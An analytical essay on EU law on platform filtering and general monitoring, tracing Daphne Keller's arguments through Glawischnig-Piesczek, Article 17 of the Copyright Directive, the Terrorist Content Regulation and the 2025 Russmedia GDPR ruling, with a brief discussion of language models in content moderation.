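In 2019, Keller wrote that human review remained critical for understanding the message of new material. That was fair given the software of the time, but it is now out of date. A current language model can process a whole post, including the headline and the user's comment, and will usually distinguish calling Glawischnig-Piesczek a corrupt oaf from reporting that someone else did.

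Her 2017 claim that stay-down systems cannot allow for context therefore holds only for systems that just match content. A platform could now use a fingerprint to find copies of a war video and a language model to examine how each uploader presents it. Some legal errors would remain, but this could prevent many of those in her examples. It might also create a new problem under the CJEU's Glawischnig-Piesczek ruling, because using a model to decide whether a reworded post is defamatory looks very much like the independent assessment that courts may not require under that ruling.

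It is less clear how reliably models do this on real platforms. A paper for the Toda Peace Institute reports significant advances in detecting hate speech, but also difficulty with nuance and implied meaning. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* finds that platforms' rules often depend on what an author intended, while most detection models make no attempt to capture intent. Findings like these date quickly, so an older classifier's shortcomings are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

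The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* summarises a study in which Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems. They built artificial sentences by combining "all" or "some", the name of a group and a hateful phrase, and some of the sentences also called for hostility or harm. The systems agreed more about statements on race, gender and sexual orientation than about those on class or education. A system from the French company Mistral was the most likely to classify a sentence as hate speech, while OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the more measured. Isolated sentences cannot show whether a model would recognise a quotation in a news story, and GPT-4o is an old model by now. But the disagreement may persist as models improve, because two models can understand a sentence equally well and still apply different thresholds for hate speech.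 A platform's choice of model therefore partly decides which lawful posts it removes.

Some of Keller's older objections also still apply because the relevant facts are not in the post. However well a model handles language, it cannot determine from a post whether Viacom's marketing department authorised a clip, or whether an accusation of corruption is true. Scale also remains a problem, since a model that wrongly flagged only one lawful post in 100,000 would still flag about 7,200 a day at the volume Keller used.

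Her own recent writing relies less on the weaknesses of software. Keller (2026), in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*, criticises a later CJEU decision that requires an advertising site to screen uploads for sensitive personal data. She does not discuss how accurately AI could do this. She argues that a platform that reviews uploads may lose its legal protection if it learns of facts that suggest illegality, and so has reason to remove whatever looks risky. More accurate software would not take away that incentive. If a model rated a post as probably lawful, a cautious platform could still find it safer to delete the post.

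## How has her argument fared under Article 17 and later EU law?

Glawischnig-Piesczek concerned what a court may order after finding a particular post illegal. Earlier in 2019, EU legislators had adopted a much broader rule, Article 17 of the Copyright Directive, which applies to a whole class of platforms without any lawsuit. Keller argued that Article 17 would have the same effects on lawful speech as a court-ordered filter.

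### What Article 17 requires

According to the text reproduced in the CJEU's *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), Article 17 covers services that store large amounts of copyrighted work uploaded by their users and organise and promote it for profit. YouTube is the obvious example. The article does not cover non-profit encyclopedias, online marketplaces or private cloud storage.

For copyright claims against the platforms it covers, Article 17 removes the immunity that the eCommerce Directive gives to hosts. It treats the platform itself as communicating its users' uploads to the public, so the platform needs a licence from the copyright owner. A platform without a licence is liable unless it can show that it did three things:

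- made "best efforts" to obtain one;
- made best efforts, by high professional standards, to keep specific works off the service once their owners had supplied the necessary information;
- acted quickly on complaints, and made best efforts to stop the same works from being uploaded again.

Other paragraphs of Article 17 protect users. Cooperation between platforms and copyright owners must not block lawful uploads, and users in every Member State must be able to rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Platforms must offer a complaints procedure in which a person reviews decisions to block or remove an upload. The article also rules out any general monitoring obligation.

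Young, small firms have lighter duties. A service that has been available in the EU for less than three years and has an annual turnover below €10 million only has to seek licences and respond to complaints. If it has more than 5 million monthly visitors, it must also try to keep out works that owners have already complained about. The exemption ends after three years, even if the company is still small. After that, a court must still consider the platform's size and the cost of available tools when deciding whether its efforts were good enough.

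### The Senate hearing

In March 2020, Keller testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee at a hearing on how other countries were dealing with digital piracy. She argued there, and in written answers the following month, that Article 17 in practice required filtering. The article never mentions filters, but a large platform has no other practical way to compare every upload with a list of protected works.

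She also argued that Article 17 required a distinction that machines could not make, since a platform must block a pirated clip but leave up a parody that contains the same footage.

Her remaining objection was that established companies could afford a filter like YouTube's Content ID, which had cost more than $100 million, but new rivals could not. That figure is a poor guide to a rival's costs, because a rival could buy filtering from a vendor such as Audible Magic. The rival would still have to handle users' complaints and prove that its efforts were adequate, so a small company that chooses a cheaper filter takes a legal risk that YouTube does not.

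The written answers also dealt with a narrower rule that would cover only repeat uploads by the same user. It would resemble the orders the CJEU had allowed in L'Oréal and Tommy Hilfiger, and would leave other users' uploads uninspected. But it would do little for a film studio, because someone else can upload the next copy.

McCoy (2020) presented the film studios' case in *Testimony of Stanford K. McCoy*, on behalf of the Motion Picture Association, whose members include Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. McCoy argued that notice and takedown had failed because nothing stopped removed works from being uploaded again, so studios had to keep sending complaints. McCoy also argued that platforms profited from piracy at creators' expense and rarely acted unless governments pressed them or they risked liability. On this view, a company that organises and promotes uploads should share the cost of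 policing them.

McCoy rejected the comparison with censorship, saying that "IP enforcement is not censorship." That is true of removing a pirated film, but Keller objected to filters removing parody along with it, and McCoy offered no evidence on how often that happens. The detailed evidence in the testimony was about a different remedy, court orders requiring internet providers to block pirate sites. According to the association's internal data, these orders cut traffic to a targeted domain by 70% on average. Sites devoted to piracy contain little lawful speech, so evidence about blocking them has little bearing on filtering on YouTube.

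McCoy was also unenthusiastic about Article 17. The studios thought legislators had weakened a good proposal and left it "disappointingly muddled". They also thought existing EU law already made the more active platforms liable. McCoy concluded that the directive so far offered no lessons for American legislators.

### Why Article 17 survived Poland's challenge

In May 2019, Poland asked the CJEU to annul Article 17's filtering provisions, or failing that the whole article, arguing that they violated freedom of expression. The Parliament and the Council denied that Article 17 limited free expression. They also argued that the legislature would not be responsible if platforms restricted lawful speech.

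The CJEU rejected that defence in April 2022. It found that platforms had to review uploads before publication and that, depending on the number and type of files, they could do so only with automatic tools. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them had been able to name an alternative. The court concluded that Article 17 limited users' freedom of expression and that the legislature was responsible for this limitation. Keller was therefore right to describe Article 17 as a filtering mandate in practice.

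The judges nevertheless upheld Article 17, because they thought its safeguards made the limitation proportionate. Poland had suggested keeping only the duties to seek licences and respond to complaints. The judges agreed that this would restrict speech less, but found that it would protect copyright less effectively.

Much of the judges' reasoning depends on a difference in wording. Platforms need only make "best efforts" to block infringing works, but they must ensure that lawful uploads are not blocked. The judges inferred that platforms may not use measures that filter and block lawful content at upload. They repeated their warning from the SABAM litigation that a filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

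The judges did not examine whether any existing filter could meet this condition. If Keller was right that filters could not tell a parody from a pirated clip, platforms must block less under the judgment.

### How the "independent assessment" limit came to protect users

The CJEU applied the limit on independent assessment from Glawischnig-Piesczek to the ban on general monitoring in Article 17. Keller had criticised that limit as an obstacle to human review. Under Article 17, a platform cannot be required to block an upload if, to find it unlawful, the platform would have to assess the content independently in light of information from the copyright owner and the exceptions to copyright.

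Suppose a studio gives a platform the fingerprint of a film. One user uploads the whole film, and another uploads a ten-minute review containing 30 seconds of it. The filter will find both. The platform can be expected to block the full film, but it need not block the review at upload if someone would have to consider whether the clips serve the review. The studio can still send a complaint, with enough explanation for the platform to see that the upload is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The length of the match won't always show whether an upload is legal, since a parody may lawfully reproduce an entire photograph.

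The judges thus used a rule that Keller had criticised as a threat to users to protect them. The judgment also weakens her reading of the rule. In December 2019, Keller had written that Glawischnig-Piesczek raised questions about the human review required by the Copyright Directive. The judges saw no conflict between the limit on independent assessment and human review of complaints, and relied on both within a few paragraphs. This fits von Danwitz's view that the limit concerns which posts a platform must block, not who may check the results. However, the judges did not explain how the two fit together, and a review after a complaint is not the same as a check before removal.

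The protection is also weaker in practice than on paper. Article 17 makes a platform liable to the copyright owner for an infringing upload, but not to a user whose parody it blocks. If users contest as few removals as they have under American law, complaints will correct few errors. The judges also did not decide whether particular national laws or platforms' filters were compatible with free expression. The Commission's review of the directive, due no earlier than June 2026, could examine what platforms have blocked.

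When Keller commented briefly on the judgment in April 2026, she was using it to show what a later ruling lacked. She described Article 17 as a monitoring duty created by special legislation, which the judges had accepted because it had multiple safeguards, including the protection for parody and the complaints procedure.

### The Terrorist Content Regulation

Keller's warnings about the Terrorist Content Regulation can also be compared with the final law. When she wrote in December 2019, the Commission, the Council and the Parliament were negotiating over three drafts. The Commission's and the Council's drafts would have let national authorities require platforms to take "proactive measures", including using automated tools to find copies of removed material and new terrorist content. The Parliament's draft contained no such obligation. All three required safeguards for any automated tools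 a platform used, but only the Parliament's made human oversight mandatory in every case.

Keller thought the drafts conflicted with Glawischnig-Piesczek because, on her reading, the ruling let an authority impose the software but not the human oversight. She also doubted that an authority could order a platform to detect new terrorist content, since nobody would have specified it in advance. Finally, she pointed out that police forces might issue these orders, whereas the CJEU had approved an order from a court.

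The final regulation, adopted in April 2021, was closer to the Parliament's position. Under Article 5, a platform that an authority has found to be exposed to terrorist content must take measures against that content, but the authority may not require the platform to use automated tools. If the platform chooses technical measures, it must provide safeguards against wrongful removal, in particular human oversight and verification. The regulation also exempts material published for education, journalism, art or research, or to counter terrorism.

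Under the final text, authorities cannot require platforms to use filters, and platforms that adopt them anyway must provide human oversight. This removes her main objection to the drafts, but platforms still face pressure to filter. They generally have one hour to carry out a removal order, and an authority that finds their measures inadequate can require further ones. A large platform may well conclude, as it would under Article 17, that software is the only practical way to comply.

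### Russmedia and data protection law

By 2022, EU law had accepted some filtering and added protections for users. In December 2025, the CJEU approved a duty to screen uploads, with few of those protections.

The CJEU's *Data protection* (2025), a press release on the Russmedia case, describes an advertisement that an unidentified person placed in August 2018 on Publi24, a Romanian classified-ads site owned by Russmedia. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, and included her telephone number and photographs used without her consent. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, a second court ruled for the company, and a third asked the CJEU for guidance.

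The judges decided the case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They held that Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in its users' advertisements, meaning it shared responsibility for how and why the data was processed. Before publishing advertisements, a site in this position must identify those that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies. It must also take measures to keep other sites from copying such advertisements unlawfully.

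The judges wanted a check before publication because, although Russmedia had responded about as fast as anyone could expect, the woman was still left with copies she could not control. According to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025), the judges reasoned that the risk is more serious because it may be difficult or impossible to have such data deleted once others have copied it.

In *Russmedia Digital og Inform Media Press* (2025), the CJEU added that a site cannot avoid these duties by relying on the eCommerce Directive. This has some textual support, since the Danish version of the judgment quotes a recital in the directive that leaves the protection of personal data solely to data protection law.

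### Why Keller thinks the limits on monitoring are at risk

Keller argues that the ruling gives claimants a way around the rules that protect online speech. If she posted a falsehood about the French politician Marine Le Pen on the social network Bluesky, Le Pen could complain of defamation. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has replaced the eCommerce Directive's rules on hosting and monitoring, would apply. Bluesky would have to act on the complaint, tell Keller about any removal and let her appeal. But Le Pen could instead describe the same post as unlawful processing of her personal data, and argue that Bluesky had no immunity and had to screen uploads. She could also argue that Bluesky should not notify Keller, because courts and regulators have generally held that search engines may not notify publishers when they delist pages under the GDPR.

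Glawischnig-Piesczek might have found this route attractive. The GDPR treats political opinions as sensitive data, and the comment concerned her alleged membership of a "fascist party". A court could still find that an exception applied to a public figure's politics, but Facebook could not have assumed that it would.

The Russmedia judges said that the screening duty they imposed was not general monitoring. Keller finds this odd, because they had also held that the directive containing the ban on general monitoring did not apply. Under L'Oréal, a duty to inspect every advertisement would have been general monitoring. She argues that it would also be general under Glawischnig-Piesczek, because Publi24 must assess for itself whether new uploads are lawful. She criticised that ruling's limit on independent assessment in 2019, but now relies on it as a standard that protects platforms and their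 users. She expects claimants to argue that the judges have changed the meaning of general monitoring again, and that the DSA therefore allows similar duties.

Keller contrasts the Russmedia ruling with the Polish case, in which the court upheld Article 17 because of its safeguards. The Russmedia judges mentioned no complaints procedure for advertisers and no protection for lawful expression. They also required sites to identify people who post sensitive data. She thinks this could turn a site with a section for sex workers into a register of them.

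Keller also repeats her argument about costs. Large platforms can adapt the screening systems they already have, while many small ones have only recently spent money on complying with the DSA. Russmedia did not even file a brief before the CJEU. Keller suggests that if Facebook Marketplace has replaced local advertising sites in five years, the ruling may be a significant reason. That is a prediction, but the new duties plainly lack Article 17's allowance for young firms.

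### Could courts read Russmedia more narrowly?

Some lawyers share her view of the conflict between the two laws. The law firm Linklaters reads the ruling as suggesting that the GDPR inherently takes precedence over other digital regulations. According to a commentary on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, however, the reasoning rests on the case's specific combination of sensitive content, harmful intent, anonymous posting and broad commercial rights over users' advertisements. A court could therefore decline to apply the ruling to an ordinary social network, although the commentary also describes a wider tendency to treat platforms as controllers.

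*Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts* (Keller, 2026) considers this and other ways to narrow the ruling. The judges said that the appropriate measures depend on the circumstances and on the likelihood and severity of the risks, which would let a court demand less of a recipe site. But Keller doubts that Publi24 was unusual. It sorted advertisements into categories and decided how to present them, much as YouTube organises videos. The CJEU had let YouTube keep its immunity in 2021. Even the European Commission had told the judges that Publi24's terms of service were not unusual. A site also could not limit its screening to the most harmful advertisements, because it has to look through the others to find them.

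Keller credits the legal scholar Tobias Mast with a different argument, that the ruling interprets a law that no longer applies. The eCommerce Directive expressly excluded questions covered by data protection law. The DSA is only "without prejudice" to the GDPR, and the GDPR uses the same phrase about the eCommerce Directive's liability rules. Courts could take this to mean that neither law overrides the other, and try to apply both. The DSA's ban on general monitoring may also be stronger, since the old ban restricted only Member States and the new one arguably restricts EU authorities too.

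Keller would like Mast to be right, but she has heard doubts from several European specialists and thinks the wording could support either side. She has more hope that national judges will consider freedom of expression, which the Russmedia judges neither discussed nor dismissed. But a narrower reading helps users only if a platform argues for it in court, and Keller expects most platforms to filter more and settle claims instead.

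Later cases have not made the narrow reading easier to defend. In *Does social media's liability shield still hold after recent EU court rulings?*, Brandstätter (2026) reported in September that the Russmedia and Coyote cases and a judgment about YouTube together pointed to greater responsibility for platforms that influence how content spreads, arrange it by algorithm, or learn about it through commercial relationships with creators. Most large social networks do at least one of these things.
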